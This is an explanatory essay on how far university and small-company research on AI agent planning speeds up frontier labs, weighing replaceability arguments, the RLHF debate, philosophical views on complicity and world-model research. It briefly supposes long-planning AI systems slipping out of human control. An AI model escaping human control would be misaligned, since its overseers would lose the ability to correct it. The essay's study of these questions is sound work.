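# How much outside research on agent planning speeds up frontier AI

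## Outside groups, frontier labs and the meaning of a counterfactual speedup

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as booking a trip or repairing software. The most capable ones come from a few large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities, nonprofits and small companies also work on agents, particularly on how to make them plan, and they publish most of their findings, which the large companies can then use. People disagree about how much sooner capable agents arrive because of this outside work. The question matters most to people who think such agents could be dangerous and want more time to prepare for them.

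A university researcher worries that AI systems able to carry out long plans could slip out of human control, or do great harm in the wrong hands. She also has an idea that would make agents plan noticeably better. If she publishes it, a large company may have better agents next year. If she keeps it to herself, she loses a paper, and other researchers lose a method they might have used to study agents or keep them in check. The company may still have better agents next year, because someone there had the same idea a month later. Her choice therefore depends on how much sooner companies would get the idea if she published it. Publishing adds almost nothing to the danger if they were going to reach the idea within weeks, but it might add a lot if they would have missed it for three years.

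### How an agent plans

Suppose the agent has to book a trip from Leeds to Lisbon for someone attending a conference that starts at nine on Tuesday morning, for under €400 including a hotel. The agent's language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't book anything by itself. It needs a scaffold, which is the code and prompts that let the model act in steps, use tools or search. The scaffold describes the task to the model, passes the model's chosen action (such as looking up Monday flights) to a website, and copies the result back into the model's input. This repeats until the agent has booked the trip or run out of time.

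The simplest agent takes whatever step looks best at the moment. When booking a trip, it might buy a non-refundable ticket for a cheap Monday night flight, then find that the last train from the airport leaves before the plane lands and that the only hotel within reach costs €300. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by considering where they lead. An agent that planned would have checked the train and the hotel before buying the ticket.

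Agents commonly plan by search, listing alternatives and comparing them before committing to one. Six flights, eight hotels and three ways into town make 144 combinations, which a computer can easily compare. But the number multiplies with each step. With ten options at each step, a six-step task has a million possible sequences, and repairing a large program can take hundreds of steps. A good search method therefore has to drop most sequences without examining them closely, and a lot of the research is about which ones to drop.

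The agent also needs to compare actions it hasn't taken, since it can't buy every ticket to see what happens. It does this with a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of an action. For the trip, the world model might predict that the airline's next page offers no refund, or that a landing at 23:40 misses the last train. It can be a separate network or the same language model prompted to describe the next page. Its mistakes carry over into the plan. If it predicts a night bus that doesn't exist, the search will choose a route that leaves the traveller at the airport, and small errors like this accumulate over a long sequence of actions.

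Suppose a researcher builds an agent that, before each click, predicts the results of several candidate clicks, scores the predictions, and makes only the click with the best score. She can write this as a scaffold around a model that she rents by the hour, without training anything. Small teams can work on planning only because of this low cost, which also makes her method easy for a large company to copy.

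### Three questions about one idea

A frontier lab here means a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, named five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. An outside group is a university team, nonprofit or small company that does its research without a frontier lab's internal models, computing power ("compute") or staff, though it may rent the models that a lab sells to everyone. The two categories can overlap, since a professor can spend four days a week at a university and the fifth at a lab.

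Replaceability is the extent to which others would have produced the same result without the original researcher. The counterfactual speedup is how much earlier a level of capability arrives because of a piece of work. If agents can first reliably book trips in June 2028, but would have reached that point in August 2028 without a particular paper, the paper's counterfactual speedup is two months. Nobody observes the August date, and most of the disagreement is about how to estimate it.

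The speedup is easily confused with other quantities. If her method doubles an agent's success rate on a standard test, that measures how good the method is, but a lab that already has something equivalent gains nothing from it. If the lab would have found the method six months after she did, her lead time is six months, but the speedup can be much shorter because the lab may take five of those months to put the method to use. Better planning also barely brings the date forward if something else is limiting agents, such as websites that block them.

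People also confuse three questions about an idea: who found it first, who deserves the credit, and how much later it would have come without a particular person's work. A different person may stand out on each question. Suppose an engineer at a lab builds the click-predicting method in January and tells nobody outside. The researcher, unaware of this, publishes the method in March. In May a student at another university rewrites her code so that it costs a tenth as much to run, and every lab adopts the student's version. The engineer was first, but by academic custom the researcher gets the credit, because she worked independently and put the method where others could check it. Her paper didn't help the engineer's lab, which already had the method, and the other labs may have ignored it until the student made it cheaper to run. The student will probably get little credit but may have contributed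 more to the speedup than anyone else.

When a lab's staff say they had an idea long before a paper came out, they are claiming to have been first. If they are right, the paper didn't speed up that lab, but it may have sped up others. A paper's thousand citations are somewhat unreliable evidence about credit. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared computing resources with citations for papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and most current agents. It found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more-cited work. Citations therefore partly follow resources, and they don't show when the same idea would have appeared elsewhere.

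### What each side has to work with

The labs' research budgets now match those of the largest drug companies. A chart in the trade publication R&D World lists Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, above the ongoing R&D of Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer. Much of the money goes on chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes its figure for the same six months from the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Both amounts probably include some of the same chips, so adding them would count those chips twice.

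Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous six months. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the quarter's spending at nearly $10 billion, against $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. Dollar figures somewhat overstate the growth in Anthropic's computing power, because $5.0 billion of the quarter's bill was for short-term contracts, which the company says cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Still, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, so the gap between the labs and everyone else will not close soon.

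The figures for OpenAI are rougher. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter alone. None of these figures covers only research. Labs also need chips to answer their customers' requests, which is why Epoch AI, where it has the data, splits a company's spending into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest. A lab's total compute spending is therefore an upper limit on its research compute spending, and may be well above it.

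Chips matter to the researcher's question because they limit how many ideas a group can test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes progress in AI software as trying ideas and seeing which work, which requires both researchers to come up with ideas and compute to test them. Outside groups have plenty of researchers but very little compute. Hao and colleagues examined papers accepted at eight large conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found that they used a median of four GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Epoch AI calculates that the electric power OpenAI has disclosed for its data centres corresponds to about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia GPU for AI work.

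That comparison sets one project against a whole company, including the GPUs that serve its customers, so the ratio shouldn't be taken literally. The median of four GPUs is also uncertain, because only about one paper in six gave a number, and where Hao and colleagues could check a paper against its first author's account, 46% of the authors had used more than the paper stated. Doubling or tripling the median would make no practical difference to the contrast with a lab. But having so few GPUs does affect the choice of topic. Nearly half of the papers studied inference, which means running a model that someone else has already trained, and only 13% studied pre-training, the expensive first stage of building one. A planning scaffold like the researcher's is inference work, and she can test it on rented or freely downloadable models.

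Researchers have moved into industry along with the money. A study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades by linking their publications to Census Bureau employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Pay is an obvious reason. Earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who moved to industry permanently then published 65% fewer papers a year and took out far more patents.

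The people most likely to have the researcher's idea increasingly work for companies, which makes a lab more likely to reach it without her. But they publish much less after they join, so she has no good way to check whether one of them has already had it. The study is limited as evidence about frontier labs because it counts any private employer as "industry", and the rise in moves came mainly from young researchers joining firms at least twenty years old with a thousand or more employees. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, two years after the 2019 figure.

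Which side looks dominant depends on what one counts. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, hold that the centre of gravity in AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories, and that universities should stop trying to compete at the technological frontier. Anyone who went by papers would conclude the opposite. Of the roughly 6,500 foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues collected, academic institutions account for 4,851 and industry for 1,425. (They assigned each paper to its senior author's institution, so a joint project lands wholly on one side.)

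Counts of notable AI systems use another rule. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, sorts systems by where their authors work. It treats a system as a collaboration between industry and academia when at least 30% of the authors come from each, so a model built entirely by company staff counts as industry's even if its central method came from a university paper. This is a fair record of who builds AI systems, but the researcher needs to know whose ideas went into them and when those ideas would otherwise have arrived.

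These figures all cover AI research as a whole or whole companies, and none is specific to agents or planning. The labs have only begun to publish how they divide their computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report three things, including compute allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July, and research led by AI systems used about 12%. Neither category separates planning from other research.

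Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026, or about $97 million, went to making agents plan better. Respondents to Hao and colleagues' survey typically reported four contributors to a project and about four months of work, or sixteen person-months if everyone worked full time. At an assumed $10,000 per person-month, $97 million would pay for the labour on roughly 600 such projects. Lab staff cost more than that and run bigger experiments, so the true number of attempts at the outside researcher's problem would be smaller, perhaps much smaller. But this estimate covers only one lab over six months.

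## The view that frontier labs would find the ideas anyway

Even a hundred lab projects on planning, a sixth of the rough estimate above, would be a lot of competition for one university researcher. Many people conclude that her paper can't matter much to the labs. Their argument, put as strongly as possible, runs as follows:

1. The method is useful. An agent that books trips without stranding anyone is worth money, so the labs are already looking for this method or for another that does the same job.
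2. Many capable people are looking, in several labs and outside them. They read the same papers and watch agents fail in the same ways.
3. Each extra searcher adds less than the one before, because someone else would soon have found most of what the newcomer finds.
4. One outside paper therefore moves the date of capable agents very little.

An invented example shows how quickly the benefit of adding another group shrinks as more groups search for the same method. Suppose any one group working alone would take ten years on average to find the method, and only luck decides which group finds it first. With two groups, the average wait is five years, and a third group cuts it to three years and four months. With twenty groups, the average wait is six months, and a twenty-first group cuts it by about nine days. Real groups also copy each other's mistakes, so a new group probably helps less than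 this example suggests.

The nine-day figure applies to someone deciding whether to start looking, but the researcher already has the idea. On the same assumptions, the other twenty groups would need another six months on average to find it, and her paper could save them most of that time. The wait may be shorter, since a method she found with a few GPUs was probably not so hard to find. Still, replaceability is a better reason not to worry about entering a crowded field than not to worry about publishing a finished idea.

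The premises also don't give enough support to the conclusion that her paper matters "very little". 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, used to make the same argument about jobs, saying that if you turn one down, someone else takes it, so your own effect is small. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it apologised for sometimes putting this too simply. The argument establishes that a person's true impact is less than it looks, but not how much less, so a person's contribution to a large harm could still be large.

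In the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticised the simple comparison between a worker and the person who would otherwise have taken the job, because that person would leave a gap elsewhere, which a third person would fill, and so on. Similarly, a lab engineer who would have spent the spring inventing the researcher's method can read her paper and work on something else, so the lab gains a little even if the engineer would certainly have succeeded.

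### Christiano on human feedback

Paul Christiano has stated the view most fully. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, mostly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. He meant RLHF as a first step towards safe AI, but it also made models more useful, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. Critics said that this safety work had hastened dangerous AI, and Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

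Christiano generally expected safety research to account for a small part of progress in AI capabilities, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and because extra people working at the same time bring diminishing returns. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

Only part of this view applies to outside work on planning. Outside groups do have little compute, and diminishing returns apply fully to their work. But they aren't a small fraction of the researchers. Academic institutions account for about three-quarters of papers on foundation models. Outside planning researchers are also trying to make agents plan better, which the labs want too, so a good planning paper probably speeds up the labs more than a typical safety paper does.

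The argument rests on a view about how technology develops. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, claimed in the comments that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT. Christiano replied that he thinks fundamentals matter more, while Habryka sees events as "more contingent and random". Christiano listed other things that could have affected investment just as much, including the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions about large models and Microsoft's willingness to pay. If each gets credit for a huge effect, he argued, the effects add up to far more than the total variation to be explained. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and wanted to ask how many dollars had been invested earlier than they otherwise would have been, and how much earlier.

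As a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out, the effects of individual events need not add up to 100% of the total, although variances do. If a hundred independent events each push investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical swing is $100 billion, so each event is ten times larger than an equal share of the swing. Another commenter gave the case of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other, so the whole company depended on each of them. The sum can also be far too low. In the earlier example, removing any one of the twenty-one groups delays the method by nine days, but removing all of them means it never arrives.

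Christiano also thought it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to hope that nobody uses RLHF because nobody thought of it. He expected people to avoid its risks by understanding them. He is surely right that silence can't keep a findable method out of the world for good, and those who stay silent get no warning when someone else finds it. But someone who wants more time to prepare may be content with a delay of a year, and a delay can be unstable and still last that long. (Christiano also thinks that faster progress later would cancel much of such a delay.)

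Whether RLHF was replaceable is disputed. Habryka doubted it because, when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF pipeline, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, so his example was poor evidence of what people without that motive would have done.

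Habryka's demand for independent evidence is reasonable but hard to meet. Geoffrey Irving, who started the larger OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models, later left for DeepMind. Researchers who change labs can bring methods with them, so a second lab's use of a method doesn't show that it would have found the method on its own.

A lab could also have managed with a substitute for RLHF. Christiano thought that training a model on examples of good conversations would have made much the same impression on the public. Habryka treated Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, as a test. He believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best technique, and he judged the result commercially unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Both relied on an outsider's guess about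 how Microsoft had built Sydney, so the example is weak evidence.

### LeCun's advice to students

In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told young developers at a conference in Paris not to work on large language models, because these were in the hands of large companies and "there's nothing you can bring to the table". VentureBeat's *AI pioneer LeCun to next-gen AI builders* reported the remark and the argument it started. The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs* reported that he gave students the same advice in writing, saying that big companies were already putting in enough effort.

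LeCun wanted students to work on the systems that would come after language models. He said those systems would need an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, and planning, possibly at several levels of detail, so his advice to avoid language models was not a judgment against planning research. He also believed that language models would not lead to human-like intelligence, which is a reason to avoid them even for a student who could contribute. The Decoder noted that he was promoting his own research programme.

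He has since followed his own advice. Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 he still described world models as a basis for planning and said they would have to learn from images, video and scientific data as well as text. By May he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that works on such systems, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

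The researcher's click-predicting agent falls between LeCun's two categories because it plans with a world model, but that model is a language model she rents from a large company. His advice implies that the company may develop the same ideas before she does. It gives much less reason to expect this for a student who trains a world model on video, although Meta's own research lab was already working in that area in 2024.

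### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The researcher might accept that a lab would soon find her method and still feel responsible for publishing it. Philosophers have debated such cases for decades. Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such research, but the older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on if he refuses, and that someone more zealous will take the job.

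Anyone who counts only consequences should tell George to accept, since his family would get an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong because each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do ourselves, not for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about, and Williams thought it absurd to ask him to set it aside because another man's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences.

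The researcher's case is milder, because staying silent doesn't hand the idea to someone more reckless, and other people's decisions come between her paper and any harm. But the same distinction applies to her. If a lab would have found the method in May, her paper in March may have changed little, though publishing it was still her own act.

Two years after Williams, the philosopher Jonathan Glover defended the opposite approach in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover, 2003). His main example is again a scientist who works on chemical weapons because somebody else would. A hired killer or a concentration camp guard could offer the same excuse. Glover still thought that consequences should decide the matter, but he complained that people who use the excuse tend to count them badly.

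People who argue that someone else would do the work anyway forget what else they could be doing. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, while the rival who takes it might not have done useful work otherwise. Refusing on principle may also make colleagues a little less comfortable with such jobs. Glover used the word "spirals" for effects that feed on themselves, as when a party loses votes, looks hopeless and loses more. Something similar could happen with planning research. If a striking paper draws fifty students into the subject, its author has helped create the group of researchers who could replace her.

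*Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the essay, explains that on this view an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong, but that an act often does make a difference through its side effects. Glover also objected to treating a tiny effect as no effect. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Feeling guilty, they return a week later, and this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm. By the same reasoning, forty papers that each brought capable agents nine days closer would together take away almost a year of preparation.

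Glover admitted that, on balance, side effects don't always count against taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept. In such a case, he thought, refusing just to avoid being personally involved puts too much weight on one's own character, and other people suffer for it. Williams disagreed, and evidence about lead times won't settle their disagreement.

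MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, goes further than Glover in accepting replaceability as an excuse. He argues that it can be better to take a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and give much of the salary away than to take a harmless job that pays less. Someone else would have done the engineering, so the people the company harms are no worse off, and the people who receive the donations gain. His condition for the petrochemical case is that the donor does no more harm than the replacement would have done. He doesn't extend the argument to contract killing.

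The researcher may not meet that condition. George's rival would start work at about the same time as George, but a lab might take another six months to find her method, and people worried about AI progress want that extra time. She also needs a counterpart to the donations, a benefit that would not have come about without her.

### Claiming the benefit and disowning the cost

A researcher might publish a planning method so that others can use it to study agents or keep them in check. If she argues that her paper does almost no harm because the labs would have had the method within a month anyway, she has to apply the same reasoning to the benefit. The people who study agents might also have had the method within a month, in which case her paper does them almost no good.

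Suppose a paper brings a method forward by L months, and each month of earlier use does an amount of good b in safety work and an amount of harm c in more capable agents. The net effect of publishing is then L × (b − c). If others would soon have found the method anyway, L is small, and so are both the benefit and the harm. When c is greater than b, a small L reduces the net harm but doesn't turn it into a benefit.

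People make the same mistake in other arguments about AI risk. The post *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* is about research into preventing suffering on an enormous scale. Some people call this research less valuable than work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), because well-aligned AI systems could do it later. But OpenAI's alignment team, among others, planned to hand much of the alignment work to AI systems too, so the value of that work should be discounted for the same reason. One person replied that he did discount it. The post's author still thought alignment work was more likely to make a difference, but by a smaller margin than people claim.

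The researcher's best reply is that publishing her method may bring safety work forward by more than it brings capabilities forward. Far more people work on improving agents than on checking what agents do, because labs can sell better agents. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its AI research compute in one week is consistent with this. A lab might also keep its own version of the method secret, so outside safety researchers would have to wait for someone else to publish. Suppose that without her paper, labs would have had the method one month later, but a tool that uses it to spot an agent's harmful actions would have come twelve months later. If b is the benefit of having the tool a month earlier and c is the harm of labs having the method a month earlier, the net effect of publishing is 12b − c, which is positive as long as b is more than a twelfth of c.

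This reply is sound, but it helps her only if someone does the safety work. A paper that makes agents better at booking trips, with a closing paragraph about possible uses in oversight, still saves the labs a month and leaves the neglected safety work to others. She would do better to build the monitoring tool herself or find someone who will. She should also ask whether she could publish the tool without the general planner.

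People can be inconsistent about whether research would have happened without them, and Habryka complained that this had happened with RLHF. In his comments on Christiano's post, he recalled earlier conversations in which people who worked on RLHF had defended it as work that might well not happen otherwise. After ChatGPT succeeded, he said, they argued that others would have done it anyway. He added that he might be misremembering some of the details.

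Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to do RLHF sooner or later. He saw the value in doing it early, before it mattered commercially, so that safety researchers could start on more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. This position is consistent, and it implies that b was large and c was small in those years, since there was not yet much of a product for RLHF to improve.

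Christiano still thought the work on RLHF was worthwhile, but the argument against its impact that he found most compelling concerns this same head start. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models of GPT-3's generation and seem to have started working only later. He had expected some of them to show results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He conceded that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that work better at small scale.

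## The view that a small group can supply a decisive idea early

Waiting for others to develop RLHF would have made little difference only if they were going to develop it soon. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, posted on LessWrong in 2023, staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued that people too readily assume others will soon develop the same idea. Their example of a dangerous argument was Christiano's defence of RLHF. They compared research to a market, which is efficient only when many well-informed people compete to find bargains. They argued that AI research lacked this competition because few people worked at the cutting edge, and those few felt little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher might therefore not occur to anyone else for a long time.

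In the earlier example of twenty groups, a twenty-first saved only nine days because all the others were already working on the right approach. Suppose instead that the twenty groups work for labs and all spend five years on a different approach before turning to the right one. An outside group that starts on the right approach today would then save about fifteen months on average, even though it is no better at research than the twenty-first group was.

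The Conjecture staff cited chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, as an example of a neglected idea. By their account, a small group around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Labs then trained models to use it. Anyone with access to a model could have found it, so it is the kind of discovery an outside group can make.

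One commenter disputed nearly all of this, writing that people who want a model to solve maths problems would naturally try the trick, and that lab staff had discussed it many times. The commenter also argued that it caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit, so the delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive. The Conjecture staff answered that several sources had told them the AI Dungeon story, and that the trick had attracted investment by making models look more impressive. Both sides could be partly right. The players may well have been first, but a lead of a few years matters little if models could use the trick properly only in the last few months of it.

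### Does an early gain grow?

The Conjecture staff also drew a graph in which a small early jump in progress brought dangerous AI much closer. They reasoned that progress is roughly exponential for a while, so early gains compound. Commenters replied that the jump in the graph wasn't small, since it roughly doubled capability, and that the time saved by an early jump doesn't grow under exponential progress. If capability doubles every year, a method that raises it by 10% makes every later milestone arrive log₂(1.1) years, or about fifty days, sooner, whether the method arrives in 2026 or 2030.

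The Conjecture staff said that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, and gave another example. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment now, and the money grows by 20% a year, it will be worth about $12 billion in ten years. A commenter rightly asked why the discovery should be worth the same sum now as later. When total investment is $10 billion and growing by 20% a year, an extra $2 billion puts it a year ahead of schedule. At $100 billion, the same sum puts it about forty days ahead. An early discovery therefore saves more time than a later one if each brings in the same sum, but not if each raises investment by the same percentage.

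Their argument about the direction of the field is harder to answer. They didn't think AI had to be built around large general-purpose language models. They said GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made scaling popular, and that without them researchers might have settled on systems of explicit rules, or on many small networks that each handle part of a problem. If they are right, a small group could occasionally change the direction of the whole field. But nobody can rerun the last ten years to check, and a group that draws researchers towards a worse approach would delay capable agents.

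Their point about commercial pressure, at least, is weaker than it was in 2023. Labs now compete for tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so they should be quicker to adopt anything useful. But they can still miss an idea if they all work on the same thing, and Ilya Sutskever thinks the success of scaling led them to do that.

### Sutskever's small experiments

Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current wave of AI in 2012, and co-founded OpenAI. He now runs a much smaller company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, in which people tried things to see what worked. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies put more data and computing power into one recipe. He said companies liked scaling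 because it was a low-risk investment. They could count on some improvement from a larger model, whereas researchers looking for new ideas might find none.

As a result, Sutskever said, there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He expected further scaling to help but not to transform everything, so the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He also doubted that copies of himself would add much, because research needs people who think differently from one another. This is a good reason to expect more from an outside group than from another team at a lab, provided the outsiders think differently.

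Sutskever argued that important ideas need surprisingly little compute to test. AlexNet used two GPUs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used between 8 and 64 GPUs of 2017. Sutskever guessed that 64 of those would equal about two current ones. He also mentioned ResNet, an image network, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but gave no numbers for them. If his guess is right, the median of four GPUs that Hao and colleagues found would be roughly enough for the largest experiment in the transformer paper.

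Of these four ideas, only AlexNet came from an outside group, at the University of Toronto. The transformer came from Google, ResNet from Microsoft and o1 from OpenAI. Large companies can run small experiments too, and can run many at once. The GPU counts also leave out failed attempts. A few famous successes recalled in an interview can't replace systematic data on how much compute innovations required.

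Patel also noted that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people adopted it as it proved itself at increasing levels of compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with fifty ideas, would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that larger companies spend much of their compute on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

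Sutskever has an interest in the answer, since investors in SSI are betting that a company can compete without the largest computers. Even if he is right about SSI, $3 billion buys far more computing power than four GPUs provide. Patel's objection is strongest against outside groups that invent new ways to train models, because they usually can't show that their methods still work at a lab's scale. It applies less to the university researcher with the click-predicting agent, who can test her scaffold on a lab's best public model by paying for each use.

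A small company may also affect the labs without publishing anything. Sutskever declined to explain his ideas about how models could learn more like people, saying that companies no longer discuss all such ideas freely. Patel suggested that one company might find the right approach and that others would learn from its product how to copy it. Sutskever thought rivals would learn only that something different was possible, and would then try to work out how. He noted that other companies had "scrambled" after each past advance and produced something similar. If this continues, a secret discovery could still save the labs time, because they would know where to look.

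### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun's advice to students also implies that if labs put nearly everything into language models, a small group can get ahead of them by working on something else. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". In *World Models*, lecture slides from April, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear the dinner table. He also asked why agents need enormous numbers of examples, when they might solve a new problem at the first attempt by searching for a solution. He proposed world models as the answer to both questions.

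He left Meta to pursue this at AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to French Tech Journal. That is a huge first round, but it would cover only about ten days of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure.

AMI's researchers mostly use a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA compresses each video frame into a list of numbers and predicts the next list, whereas most video models predict every pixel of the next frame, including irrelevant details such as the movement of leaves. To plan, a JEPA system compresses a picture of the goal in the same way and looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to the compressed goal. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that planning takes about 16 seconds per action with V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model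 from Meta, compared with about four minutes with generated pixels.

Long plans are still difficult for a single world model. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), a collaboration between AMI and three research institutions, tackled this by stacking several world models. Each model predicts in steps twice as long as the model below and uses its own compressed description of the scene. The top model makes a rough plan, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the model below, and so on down to individual movements. An AI travel agent built this way might first decide to be in Lisbon by Monday evening, then choose a flight, then work out what to click.

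Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to cross a maze. A single model succeeded 18% of the time, while a stack of three succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation to plan. The higher models had learned to track the ant's position and ignore the exact pose of its legs. To test whether this mattered, the team also tried a stack whose levels all shared one description. That version did better than a single model, but the full method succeeded nearly twice as often in the maze.

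More levels didn't always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and three levels did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. The planner was tested only in simulation and on recorded robot video. A forerunner from April, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), provides better evidence because it used real robots. Given only a picture of the result, its two-level planner got a robot arm to pick up a cup and put it in the right place 70% of the time, while the single-level planner always failed. Models like these may also predict badly in unfamiliar conditions. Wang, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, are trying to fix this in *AdaJEPA* (2026) with a model that adapts during use.

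These are real advances in planning from groups much smaller than a frontier lab, but it is less clear that the labs neglected the direction. LeCun developed much of the JEPA approach while he worked at Meta, and Meta's researchers have continued the work since he left. In the same month as H-JEPA, a team mostly at Meta published *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which trained JEPA world models on recordings from twelve kinds of robot. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Prediction error fell predictably as training compute rose. On simulated tasks that required moving objects and planning several steps ahead, only models trained with more than 10²² calculations succeeded.

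So the groups with larger budgets may win in this direction too. But RoboJEPA plans at a single timescale, so AMI and its partners may be ahead of Meta on stacking. Meta released its models and code, which outside groups can now build on, and Zhang and colleagues released their code. This sharing will make it hard to tell how long either side would have taken alone.

LeCun has also narrowed his claim. French Tech Journal reports that he and Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, now say they meant a "pure LLM" when they described the technology's limits. The labs' agents already combine language models with tools and search, and some may also use world models. The narrower claim is easier to defend but gives less reason to think the labs have overlooked something decisive.

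### Founding a lab

People worried about AI may have done more to speed it up by founding companies than by publishing methods. Christiano expected safety researchers to cause little of the progress in AI because they were a small part of the field. In a 2026 forum exchange, one participant objected that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge share of the last decade's progress and both have close ties to safety researchers. On this view, estimates of the safety community's effect are far too low if they leave out the founding of labs.

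The exchange was about whether this still applies. Nikola Jurkovic had recently urged people to persuade their smart friends to switch to AI safety, and those recruits might speed up AI as well. Another participant thought this effect would be much smaller than before, because ten years ago few machine-learning researchers took general AI seriously. Safety-minded people were a large share of those who did, and some helped to start labs. Now every lab is pursuing general AI, so one more person who takes it seriously makes little difference.

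The first participant replied that people can take general AI seriously without thinking for themselves about it. Many researchers now talk about general AI because it has become respectable, but still avoid stranger possibilities such as AI that improves itself. People who work out what comes next can speed up everyone else by giving them a plan to follow. The participant credited Anthropic's rapid rise partly to its staff's willingness to think this way. They also thought that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, was doing more to speed up AI than its founder believed. If so, an outside group can speed up the development of agents without inventing a method.

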